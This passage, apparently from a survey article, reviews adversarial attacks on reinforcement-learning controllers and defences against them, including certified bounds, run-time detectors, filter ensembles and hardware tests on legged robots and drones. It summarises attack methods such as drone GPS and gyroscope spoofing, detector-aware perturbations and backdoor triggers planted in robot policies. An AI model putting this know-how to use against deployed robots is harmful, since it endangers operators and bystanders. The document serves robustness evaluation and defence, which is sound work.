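The maintenance task suggests why caution can help. The policy observes how worn a machine is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and decides whether to repair it. A repair costs 2, or 5 once wear reaches 9. Suppose an ordinary policy repairs the machine once wear reaches 8, and a cautious one once it reaches 6. If an attacker makes 8.2 look like 7.5, the ordinary policy leaves a badly worn machine running, while the cautious one still repairs it. The attacker can still fool the cautious policy near 6, but a delay there is less dangerous. An overly cautious policy pays for needless repairs, which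 lowers the bound.

These results are weaker evidence than a test under attack would be. The calculation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, and a higher proved bound doesn't guarantee a higher return under an actual attack.

### Why low risk without an attack isn't enough

CVaR has another definition that explains what it can protect against. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the expected return under the worst reweighting of the policy's own trajectories:

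CVaR_q(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/q and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ makes some episodes count more and others less, so the definition includes an adversary of a kind. But this adversary can only reweight episodes that already occur without an attack, and for the worst 5%, it can increase an episode's probability at most 20-fold.

An observation attacker has no such limit. Suppose a walker without an attack falls in one episode in 1,000, scoring 900, and scores 4,500 in the rest. Its CVaR₅% is 4,428. An attack that makes it fall every time raises the probability of a fall 1,000-fold and lowers the average return to 900. Small changes in action probabilities can compound into an increase this large. If an attack makes each action in a bad sequence 10% more likely, a sequence of 100 such actions becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

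The gap is particularly wide in MuJoCo. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) notes that only the starting state is random in the simulator, and therefore adds random disturbances to the rewards to test its mixed mean-CVaR objective. The objective improved performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but random rewards don't expose a policy to the effects of incorrect observations of its own posture.

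The returns of the robust Hopper policy described earlier barely varied without an attack, but the learned adversary cut their average by 71%. CVaR training could reduce such failures only if it used attacked episodes, with an attacker that keeps adapting to the policy.

### Reweighting episodes to imitate an attacker

Advis, an alternative from Andam and colleagues that needs less computation, reweights recorded clean episodes according to what an observation attacker could do. For every recorded state, it calculates bounds on the average torques that any permitted false observation could produce. It then uses the lowest probability these bounds allow for the recorded action if that action was better than expected, and the highest if it was worse.

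Each step's weight is the ratio of this probability to the original one, and the weights multiply over time. If an attacker could reduce the probability of each of ten good actions by 20%, the sequence would count only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, as much as before. The weighted average of the returns estimates the return under attack, and training tries to raise this estimate or bring it closer to the clean return.

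The products can become extremely large or small, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each episode and increase the perturbation budget gradually. The method also learns only from recorded episodes, so it can give more weight to a rare stumble in them but can't learn from one that never occurred.

The table compares Advis with the action penalty under the strongest learned attacker. The results under attack are interquartile means with the standard deviation across episodes.

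| Task | Action penalty, clean | Action penalty, attacked | Advis, clean | Advis, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 ± 92 | 4,781 | 4,111 ± 729 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 ± 917 | 2,600 | 1,569 ± 267 |
| Walker | 6,129 | 401 ± 2,097 | 4,627 | 2,155 ± 1,463 |

Advis did better under attack on all three tasks, but it reduced clean return by about a quarter on Hopper and the walker. The spread fell on those two tasks and rose on HalfCheetah. The interquartile means leave out the extreme episodes. For example, the action-penalty walker's large standard deviation could mean that about one episode in six went well, and the interquartile mean would exclude those episodes.

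Andam and colleagues also calculated CVaR over attackers, which is the average return under the most damaging share of them. On the walker, Advis was better when this share was 2% or less, and the action penalty was better for larger shares. Smaller shares are more relevant to security, since an attacker can pick the strongest adversary.

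## Proved bounds and checks while the controller runs

Testing with trained attackers may miss a stronger one. A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including untried ones. An action certificate shows that the policy's action stays the same, a return certificate shows that the return stays above some value, and a stability certificate shows that the controlled system comes back to a target region. Run-time checks may catch or weaken an attack in progress, but they offer no proof. An operator concerned about erratic returns needs to know whether each method limits the worst episodes or only raises the average.

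### Certifying the action

The convex relaxation that Zhang and colleagues used for the action penalty can also prove that a DQN's preferred move stays the same throughout the budget around one observation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, obtain a similar guarantee through randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over random noise. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, average the Q-value of every move, and take the move with the highest average. These averages can't change abruptly when the observation shifts, so the move stays the same for any perturbation shorter than

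r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best moves, scaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With q₁ = 0.7, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the radius r is about 0.026. By comparison, changing every input of a four-frame Atari observation by one brightness step gives a perturbation of length 0.66. More noise doesn't necessarily increase r, because it also brings the averaged values closer together.

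If the certified radius exceeds the length of the perturbation at every step, the attacked episode is identical to the unattacked one, so the guarantee covers the worst episodes as well as the average. A single uncertified step breaks this guarantee, because one wrong action can change the rest of the episode.

The controller can also calculate the radius while it runs, around each observation it receives. If the radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the true observation would have produced the same move. This requires many evaluations of the network at every step, and the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty because the averages come from samples.

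Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway-driving task. RADIAL gave the largest certified radii on Freeway, and the action penalty with convex relaxation gave the largest on Pong. On Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically during play for every method. This supports the earlier suggestion that margins differ between states, although the radius is only a lower bound on the margin of the smoothed policy.

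For a walker, a proof can only limit how far the torques move, which doesn't settle what happens to the return.

### Certifying the return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly, even if some actions change. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the policy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on its observations.
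2. Keep adding fresh noise at every step when the policy is in use.
3. Run many unattacked episodes and record their returns.
4. Convert the recorded distribution into a bound for attacked episodes.

If an unattacked episode reaches some return x with probability p, an attacked one reaches it with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all observations. The attack shifts the noise that the policy receives. When the shift is small compared with σ, the noise distributions with and without the attack overlap heavily, so an outcome that is common without an attack can't become rare under one.

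The hard part of the proof is that an attacker can watch the episode and adapt. Kumar and colleagues show that no adaptive attacker can do more damage than a limiting case in which the attacker uses the whole budget to change one number in the first observation. They also construct a task in which an attack reaches this limit, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the task.

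Take the earlier walker that scores 4,500 points in 95% of unattacked episodes and 900 in the rest, and suppose that its policy is smoothed. If these probabilities are known exactly, the formula gives:

| B/σ | Good episodes, at least | Mean return, at least | Standard deviation at this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 4,320 | 785 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 4,046 | 1,195 |
| 1 | 74% | 3,566 | 1,578 |
| 2 | 36% | 2,201 | 1,729 |
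| 3 | 9% | 1,216 | 1,018 |

The last column rises and falls as in the two-outcome model. It isn't an upper limit on the spread, because at B/σ = 3 a weaker attack that makes the walker fall half the time would give a spread of 1,800.

Suppose that B/σ = 1 and that the strongest attack a tester can find makes the walker fall in 11% of episodes, for a measured return of 4,104 ± 1,126. The mean return under the worst possible attack then lies between the certified lower bound of 3,566 and the tested mean of 4,104. The clean mean minus one standard deviation is 3,535, which is close to the certified bound only by coincidence, because the clean standard deviation doesn't account for attacks. The certified bound applies only to the mean, so a single episode can still end with a return of 900.

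The same formula can bound how often episodes fail under attack, but the bound is low only if the smoothed policy almost never fails without one. A failure rate of f without an attack can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(f) + B/σ). To guarantee at most 5% failures at B/σ = 1, the policy must fail in no more than 0.41% of unattacked episodes, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 730 episodes without a failure. At B/σ = 2, the limit is 0.013% and the test takes about 22,000 episodes.

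Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. To allow for sampling error, they put a band around the whole distribution of returns. At 95% confidence, the band extends 1.4 percentage points on either side. With the 50 episodes common in tests of attacks, it would extend 19 points.

Long episodes are a more serious obstacle. If the attacker can make a change of length 0.1σ at every step, B/σ is 1 after 100 steps and about 3.2 after 1,000. In the example, the guaranteed share of good episodes is 74% at 100 steps but only about 6% at 1,000. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, but report that the certificates don't scale to a full game.

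The MuJoCo walker would fare worse. An attacker who changes all 17 readings by ε at each of 1,000 steps has B = ε√17,000, or about 130ε. Keeping B/σ at 1 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 130ε. Noise no larger than the per-reading budget, ε, already harmed the standard PPO walker.

On one-round Pong and on CartPole, the smoothed policy's certified mean reward was higher than the measured mean reward of an undefended policy under attack. The smoothed policies also scored much higher under attack than their certified means. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bound was too loose for these games or the attack was too weak.

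### From the mean to every episode

In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues apply the same conversion to percentiles. At B/σ = 1, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack. For the example walker, this lower bound is 4,500, even though up to 26% of attacked episodes could end in a fall. The certificates they plot are for the median, so those certificates don't limit how bad the worst episodes can be. For the 5th percentile under attack, the formula would use the 0.4th percentile without an attack, which is 900 for this walker. Their separate bound on the mean is about 1,450 points for the walker, much looser than the 3,566 from Kumar and colleagues' bound.

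The third bound covers every episode from a given starting state if the game has no randomness. It uses the smoothed Q-values to list the moves that a perturbation of a given size could cause in each state. A search then follows all of these moves and those possible after them, and returns the lowest total reward it finds. Two possible moves at each of 30 steps give about a billion paths, although the search discards some and reuses results for repeated states.

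Wu and colleagues report that this bound equalled the return under a PGD attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so it can be exact. But on Pong, it was above zero only for small perturbations. The bound is the strongest guarantee of the three for a deterministic game, but it doesn't apply to a robot with random starting positions and continuous torques.

Later work has mostly tightened the bounds on mean return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the smoothed policy but computes the lower bound directly by optimisation instead of deriving it from the distribution of returns. A higher lower bound on the mean is useful, but it can't rule out rare episodes with very low returns. Li and colleagues' risk-averse certificates give bad episodes more weight, but only for an attack on the first observation.

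### Certifying stability

Control engineers often use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system is stable. This is different from the Lyapunov exponents discussed earlier. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, much like an energy, and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the system must approach the target.

Such a function is hard to find for a trained policy. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top, so a natural measure of its distance from the target goes up and down. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax the condition. V may rise for a while, as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is below its current value:

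(1/M) · [w₁V(x₁) + … + w_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀)

The weights w must average at least 1. If V is 10 now and 12, 9 and 6 over the next three steps, equal weights give an average of 9, so the condition holds even though V rises at first.

Long and colleagues build V by adding a correction from a second network to the value function learned during the policy's training. A third network sets the weights. They train both new networks on simulated trajectories, with a penalty wherever the condition fails. They then tested policies trained with SAC and other algorithms, using M = 15 for a pendulum and M = 20 for a pole on a cart. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states and all 1,000,000 sampled cart states.

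These tests are strong evidence but not proofs. Finding no violation in 10,000 random states means, with 95% confidence, that violations occupy less than about 0.03% of the sampled region. An attacker might steer the system into any violating states the sample missed. The tests also left out a small area around the target, because trained policies often settle near it rather than on it.

Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs for small controllers, with only eight units per layer, that they trained together with their Lyapunov functions. A verification program checks the Lyapunov condition over a whole region instead of at sampled points. The table gives their certified volumes as shares of the region searched.

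| System | Numbers in the state | Certified, one-step condition | Certified, three-step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 7% | 16% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 61% | 66% |
| Flat model of a quadrotor drone | 6 | 3.8% | 4.2% |

The relaxed condition more than doubled the certified region for the pendulum but added little for the other two. It also made verification slower. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't applied the method to systems such as humanoids, and that formally verifying trained policies remains difficult.

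Within the certified region, the guarantee covers every starting state, not just the average one. But it assumes that the controller observes the true state, so it doesn't distinguish the gentle policy from the abrupt one in the earlier example. For the guarantee to cover an observation attack, V would have to decrease for every action that a permitted false observation could cause.

### Mapping where trajectories go

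Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, also treat the policy and its environment as one system, but map its behaviour instead of looking for a Lyapunov function. For each starting state on a grid, they calculate how fast neighbouring trajectories separate over a fixed number of steps. High values form ridges between regions of different behaviour, for example along the edge of an obstacle. They also run the policy from many random starting states and record where it ends up. If many runs end away from the goal, the policy has a trap.

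They applied this to three two-dimensional grid mazes, a car that must build up speed to leave a valley, and a pendulum, all of which have only two numbers in their state. Lunar Lander has eight, so they varied the lander's position and set the speeds, tilt and leg contacts to zero. In this slice, the combined pull of the traps was 3.9 times that of the landing pad, and runs restarted from the traps did not escape. The method is useful for finding bad episodes that an average return may hide, but the Lunar Lander test covers only landers that start upright and motionless.

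The framework also guarantees that two trajectories starting in a region will be at most e^(σ_max·T) times as far apart after T steps, where σ_max is the highest separation rate in that region. For the pendulum, Nasir and Zenati found σ_max ≈ 0.716 per step, which gives a factor of about 1.6 million over 20 steps. To keep the final difference below 0.05, the initial one must be below 0.00000003. This limit is too small to be of practical use, and it reflects the most sensitive point in the region rather than typical behaviour. The guarantee also isn't fully proved, because σ_max was computed on a grid and the rate may be higher between grid points. Like the stability certificates, it covers changes to the true state, not to the observations.

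### Detecting attacked observations

A run-time detector doesn't need a model of the environment. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for signs of tampering in the policy network. Their detector handles each observation in four steps:

1. Calculate the loss J, which is low when the policy strongly prefers its chosen action.
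2. Use the gradient to predict J after a tiny change to the observation.
3. Make the change and calculate the actual J.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual value, and raise an alarm if the difference is unusual.

The difference between the actual loss and the loss predicted from the gradient measures how sharply the loss curves. For example, when the predicted loss is 0.16 and the actual loss is 0.12, the difference is −0.04. If the differences in an unattacked run average −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an observation with a difference of 0 is four standard deviations from the average and would look suspicious.

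The difference is usually negative on ordinary observations and higher on attacked ones. An attacker searches near the true observation for one that makes a wrong action very likely. If the loss still curved steeply downwards where the search ended, another small step would have improved the attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this for an attacker who finds a local optimum, which real attacks only approximate. The detector needs little computation, with one gradient and two evaluations of the policy per observation.

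They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary observations raise a false alarm and tested double DQN policies on seven Atari games. The table gives the share of attacked observations that the detector caught, with the standard deviation across games.

| Attack | Average over seven games | Lowest game |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% ± 0.3 | 99.4% |
| DeepFool | 92.9% ± 5.2 | 86.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 85.5% ± 10.5 | 71.3% |
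| Elastic net | 80.0% ± 8.6 | 68.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted to the detector | 62.9% ± 16.3 | 38.1% |

The attacker in the last row knows about the detector and searches for perturbations that also keep the curvature measure low, while giving up at most 10% of the attack's effect on the policy. Another detector, taken from image classification, did far worse against an attacker who knew about it, catching at most 1.6% of attacked observations in any game. Tests against attackers who know about the detector are essential, because anyone who can compute perturbations from the policy's weights can probably include the detector in the calculation.

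The detector doesn't bound the return in the worst episodes. An attacker may need only one wrong action at a critical moment, and in Seaquest the adapted attack escaped detection 62% of the time. The detector also raises about ten false alarms per 1,000 steps. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report detection rates but not returns, so they don't show that the detector improves even the average return. The controller also can't recover the true observation from an alarm, so it needs a safe fallback. Stopping may work for a car, but a walking robot would fall over if it stopped in mid-stride.

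### Averaging several filters

A defence can also try to repair every observation instead of flagging suspicious ones. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, combine three filters in front of a single, unchanged DQN policy. The first adds small random noise, the second is an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct ordinary observations), and the third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns of variation in the data. The policy acts on the average of the three filtered observations.

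The tests of the defence used simulated highway driving and merging into traffic, with 100 episodes per result. The rewards below are means with standard deviations.

| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 ± 20.99 | 0.03 | 11.93 ± 0.50 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 ± 4.13 | 0.50 | 2.90 ± 0.92 | 0.69 |
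| FGSM, principal components only | 7.15 ± 5.34 | 0.26 | 8.07 ± 1.19 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, all three filters | 18.38 ± 11.26 | 0.09 | 11.49 ± 0.28 | 0.02 |

On the highway, the combined filters tripled the average reward under attack but also raised the standard deviation, as often happens when a defence works in only some episodes. When merging, the average returned almost to its clean level, and the spread was smaller than without an attack. If the collision rates come from 100 episodes, a measured rate of 0.09 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.04 to 0.16, and a measured rate of 0.02 with a true rate of up to about 0.07.

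The defence cannot fully remove the attacker's change, because the noise filter leaves it in place. Even if the other two remove it completely, a third of it reaches the policy. An attacker with three times the budget could make up for this reduction.

Mohan and colleagues tested only FGSM, which they calculated from the policy alone, ignoring the filters. An attacker who knows about the filters can calculate gradients through the autoencoder and the principal components, and average over the random noise. Until someone tests this attack, the evidence shows a better average reward against one simple attack but doesn't establish a limit on how bad the worst episodes can be.

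## What the instability means for trusting a learned controller

None of the certificates described so far covers every attacked episode of a robot as complex as the walker, so its operator has to judge it mainly by tests. The case against trusting a learned controller on that basis runs as follows:

1. Developers accept a controller because its average return in tests is high.
2. The average can hide rare episodes that go very badly.
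3. Small changes to the observations can make such episodes common.
4. An attacker or an unlucky sensor error can supply those changes.
5. A high average therefore doesn't justify deployment where a single failure is costly.

The first step describes research papers better than engineering practice. Developers of legged robots also push their robots during tests to see whether they fall. But if the pushes are random, these tests can miss rare failures, just as an average can hide them.

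Whether a learned controller is worth using depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failed run does 1,000 times as much harm as a successful run does good, the controller is worth using only if it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000. Returns rarely reflect that harm. A MuJoCo walker that falls after 200 steps still collects about 900 of its usual 4,500 points, so a fall lowers its average return by less than a score of zero in one episode would.

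### What a mean and a standard deviation can support

Cantelli's inequality limits how many episodes can fall far below the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution:

P(G ≤ μ − k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

The robust walker that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 2,908 ± 1,136 under the learned adversary. A return of 1,000, which corresponds to a fall after roughly 220 steps, is 1,908 points below the mean. The limit is therefore

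1,136² / (1,136² + 1,908²) ≈ 26%

A mean return of 2,908 with a standard deviation of 1,136 could come from 26% of episodes returning 1,000 and the rest about 3,584. It could also come from returns that follow a bell curve, with only about 5% below 1,000. An operator who sees only the mean and standard deviation can't tell these cases apart, so they can't rule out an early fall in one episode out of four.

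Without an attack, the same walker scored 4,487 ± 61, which gives a limit of 0.03%. That limit may be too low, because it relies on the standard deviation measured over 50 episodes, and a test that short can miss rare falls.

The standard Hopper policy performed consistently badly under the learned adversary, scoring 636 ± 9, compared with an average of 3,167 without an attack. By the same inequality, at most 2% of its episodes under attack could exceed 700 points.

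### Random tests and chosen attacks

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues compared random and chosen pushes on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second under a simple learned policy while forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction pushed its body. Four standard tests, all based on random pushes, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning made the robot fall every time within the same force limit.

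Both results are correct. A thousand trials without a fall show, with 95% confidence, that random pushes topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time, but they don't measure how often it falls when an attacker chooses the pushes.

Human testers were a poor substitute for the adversary. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using a joystick to push it and send it misleading commands. Only three succeeded. The fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned adversary with similarly limited information.

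### Who could supply the changes

Many published attacks require the attacker to alter the policy's input at every step. An intruder with that much access to a robot's computer could often control the motors directly, and would gain little by falsifying the observations.

However, outsiders can mislead some sensors. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who have no access to a drone's software or motors but can send it false GPS signals, disturb its gyroscope with sound or point a laser at the optical sensor that measures its motion. In simulation, the GPS and gyroscope attacks each made a PPO policy crash in every episode. But the attacks caused large errors, 1 to 20 metres for GPS and 1 to 90 degrees for the gyroscope, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could make the tiny, precise changes used against MuJoCo policies.

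Sensor errors also occur naturally. When Shi and colleagues compared a real robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against selected attacks, lists delayed motor responses and mechanical wear among the causes of degraded movement.

A natural error may be as large as an attack without following the same harmful pattern. Errors that happen to follow it may be extremely rare for a single robot, but a large fleet is more likely to encounter them. If the pattern occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day will encounter it about once a day.

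### Attacks outside the usual budget

A policy that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when an object disappears from the image. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, exploit this with an attack called SHIFT. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by gradually removing noise:

1. Before the attack, train the model on ordinary episodes to generate the next image from the previous four images and actions.
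2. During the attack, steer the generated image towards one that makes the policy choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
3. Adjust the image so that an autoencoder trained on ordinary images can reconstruct it well, which keeps it realistic.

One version keeps the real history but alters the current scene, for example by deleting a pedestrian from a crossing in a driving simulator. The other invents a history in which the car has already passed the crossing.

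The table shows results in the shooting game Doom for a DQN trained with the action penalty. Each figure is the mean and standard deviation of ten runs. An ordinary DQN scored 75 ± 4 without an attack.

| Version of SHIFT | Steps at which it steers the policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | a quarter | 62 ± 5 |
| False history | a quarter | −31 ± 206 |
| False history | all | −337 ± 43 |
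| Altered scene | all | −375 ± 13 |

The spread again rises and then falls as the attack does more damage, so this pattern is not limited to attacks with a small per-pixel budget. The result of −31 ± 206 is roughly what we would expect if a quarter of the runs failed completely.

SHIFT requires an attacker who knows the policy, its defences and the true state at every moment. Its images scored well on a test of realism, but the test used the same autoencoder that guided the attack, so a different detector might catch more of them.

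An attacker can also change the environment while leaving the observations accurate. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tests this in Overcooked, a two-dimensional cooking game. Before each game, the attacker places up to three objects, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter, and then does nothing more. The attacker uses the policy's gradients to choose objects that make the policy's usual actions less likely.

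On one kitchen layout, objects placed by the attacker cut an agent's average score from 400 to 5. Placing the objects at random cut it to 36, so the agent could fail without an attacker if someone left a few things on the counters. The attack also cut the score of an agent trained with RADIAL, which is designed to resist small changes to observations, from 288 to 51. An agent that Wang and Liu trained on altered kitchens did better, falling from 460 to 196. They report standard errors, not how much scores varied between individual games.

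Even a strict limit on pixel changes therefore covers only part of what can go wrong, as Korkmaz's tests with brighter images also suggest.

### Tests on physical robots

SHIFT, the Overcooked attack and the drone tests all used simulators, and a real robot might behave differently. The strongest evidence that such failures carry over to real robots comes from Shi and colleagues, who attacked a real four-legged robot, ANYmal. Its walking policy came from the team that won a competition for robots operating underground, held by DARPA, the US military research agency.

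A learned adversary falsified the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and sent it commands to move at up to 0.5 metres per second in changing directions. The attack destabilised the robot on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and Shi and colleagues stopped the test just before the robot fell. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot kept its balance in both simulation and reality.

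In further tests of this policy, false orientation readings, hostile commands and pushes on the feet never toppled the robot on their own, but any two of them together did. The hardware test is therefore evidence against trusting the controller under a combined attack, but it doesn't prove that an observation attack alone can make a real robot fall. However, Shi and colleagues didn't alter the joint readings, because those sensors' natural errors are negligible, whereas attacks on MuJoCo policies usually alter every reading. They also report whether the robot fell under each attack, not how often it fell over many hardware runs, so the test doesn't measure variance.

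Shi and colleagues continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the real robot withstood them too. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. This weakens the case against learned controllers in general, since developers may be able to repair the weaknesses they find. But the new search may have missed an attack that would succeed.

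A survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), suggests that attackers could do more damage with less effort by striking when a newly placed foot is likely to slip. They might predict that moment from the robot's video feed.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) includes newer hardware tests of a different threat, on a wheeled Turtlebot2 and a Fetch robot. The attacker tampers with training so that the policy behaves normally until it observes a particular trigger. One older attack of this kind lowered the average return without the trigger from 238 to 159, which a developer might notice. The new attack kept that average high, so it would not reveal the tampering.

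### Fallback controllers and safety limits

A shield can prevent a learned controller's bad action from causing an accident. It checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* that shields made learned controllers more robust in simulated F16 navigation and humanoid movement.

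Dash and colleagues object that a shield can't detect an unsafe action if it relies on the same false readings as the policy. Suppose a shield must keep a drone at least 5 metres from a wall, and an attacker shifts the drone's GPS reading 8 metres away from the wall. The drone can hit the wall while the shield calculates a gap of 8 metres.

They also tested a hybrid of a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller. The table compares the hybrid with the unprotected policy, a policy trained against an adversary, and their own method, ARMOR.

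| Controller | Crashes, GPS attack | Crashes, gyroscope attack | Successful missions, GPS / gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected policy | 100% | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Hybrid | 50% | 60% | 40% / 32% |
| Adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 82% / 78% |
| ARMOR | 0% | 0% | 87% / 83% |

The hybrid prevented about half the crashes, which made its outcomes far less predictable than the unprotected policy's. A fallback like this reduces the harm but doesn't make the controller trustworthy under these attacks.

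ARMOR first trains a policy with access to information about the attack, such as which sensor it targets. It then trains a second network to recover the same internal description of the drone's state from the last 200 time steps of sensor data. The method helped most against attacks not seen in training. When false GPS readings were the only attack used in training, the adversarially trained policy completed no missions under a gyroscope attack and crashed in 60% of them. ARMOR completed 60% without a crash. These results cover a single simulated drone, but they show that good performance against one attack may not carry over to another.

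### Conventional controllers under corrupted sensors

Replacing a learned controller with a conventional one wouldn't solve the problem if the conventional one is just as fragile. Shi and colleagues also attacked a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, which used model predictive control (MPC) to repeatedly plan ahead with an explicit model of the robot. They made it fall by combining false orientation readings with hostile commands, within the same limits as for the ANYmal.

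*Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) compares two conventional controllers for heating a building, one that uses MPC and a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which reacts to the current error and the sum of past errors. A false temperature reading disrupted both. With the PI controller, the valves for one room operated 980 times instead of 33. With MPC, the heat pump's estimated lifetime fell from 15 to 13.2 years after three months under attack.

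Direct comparisons with learned controllers mostly use random noise, and their results are mixed:

- On a fuel-tank task, *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) found reinforcement learning more robust to sensor noise than MPC.
- On a throttle valve, *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a PI controller's performance fell faster than that of two learned controllers as noise increased.
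- For a ship on a river, *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared ten noisy runs per controller. The learned controller stayed closer to the route, but a conventional PID controller, which also reacts to how fast the error changes, deviated less from its own noise-free run.

The two-legged robot in *MOBIUS* (2025) also withstood pushes of up to 0.25 metres per second with a learned policy, compared with about 0.05 with MPC. None of these comparisons used a separate adversary trained against each controller, so they don't show which kind of controller is safer under attack.

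A controller can also be fragile because of its objective rather than its neural network. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) revisits an example by the control theorist John Doyle, in which the controller with the best average performance tolerates very little change in the system it controls. Reinforcement learning with incomplete observations can produce the same weakness. Adding random disturbances during training improved robustness but reduced performance somewhat.

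The argument therefore applies to any controller, learned or conventional, that is accepted because of its average performance. It doesn't show that a conventional controller is safer.

### What aviation and space bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 of the agency's classification of systems. Level 1 systems enhance what a person can do. EASA asks for explanations of the system's behaviour and for "learning assurance", which means evidence that the whole process of building and training the model was sound. According to a report published by EASA, learning from data can make a system harder to trust in critical situations.

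A 2024 NASA report describes the evidence that could support certifying machine learning in aircraft. A developer would need to show that the model handles new, disturbed and unexpected inputs, and that it doesn't contribute to failures of the whole aircraft. The developer couldn't show either from a high average reward in undisturbed episodes.

NASA's report focuses on fixed networks trained on labelled examples. A trained policy can also be a fixed network, but its errors affect what it observes next, and there is often no single correct action to compare with its choice. Accuracy on separate test inputs is therefore not enough to certify a walking policy. The machine-learning handbook from ECSS, the European space standards body (2024), covers this kind of feedback in control loops that contain neural networks. It also covers failure-mode analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component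 can fail and what each failure would cause.

### What an acceptance decision needs

The decision to trust a learned controller should start from a stated threat. For the ANYmal, this could be an attacker who can observe what the policy observes, introduces an orientation error of up to 3 degrees, and sends hostile speed commands. The statement should also specify which sensors the attacker can't reach, since a fallback controller may depend on them.

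The next requirement is a tolerated failure rate, where failure means the harm to be avoided. A low return does not always indicate that harm. In simulation, Shi and colleagues found that an adversary trained to minimise the policy's reward did not topple the robot. A fall earned a reward of zero, while bad walking kept adding penalties, so making the robot walk badly lowered the total reward more than making it fall.

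If a share a of episodes comes under attack, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a) · f₀ + a · f₁

where f₀ and f₁ are the failure rates without and with an attack. Suppose that f₀ is 0.1% and f₁ is 50%. With attacks in 1% of episodes, the overall rate is about 0.6%, and attacks account for most of it. Keeping the overall rate below 0.2% would require attacks in fewer than about one episode in 500. For natural sensor errors, an operator can estimate a from past use. A deliberate attacker can choose to strike more often, so f₁ itself has to be tolerable.

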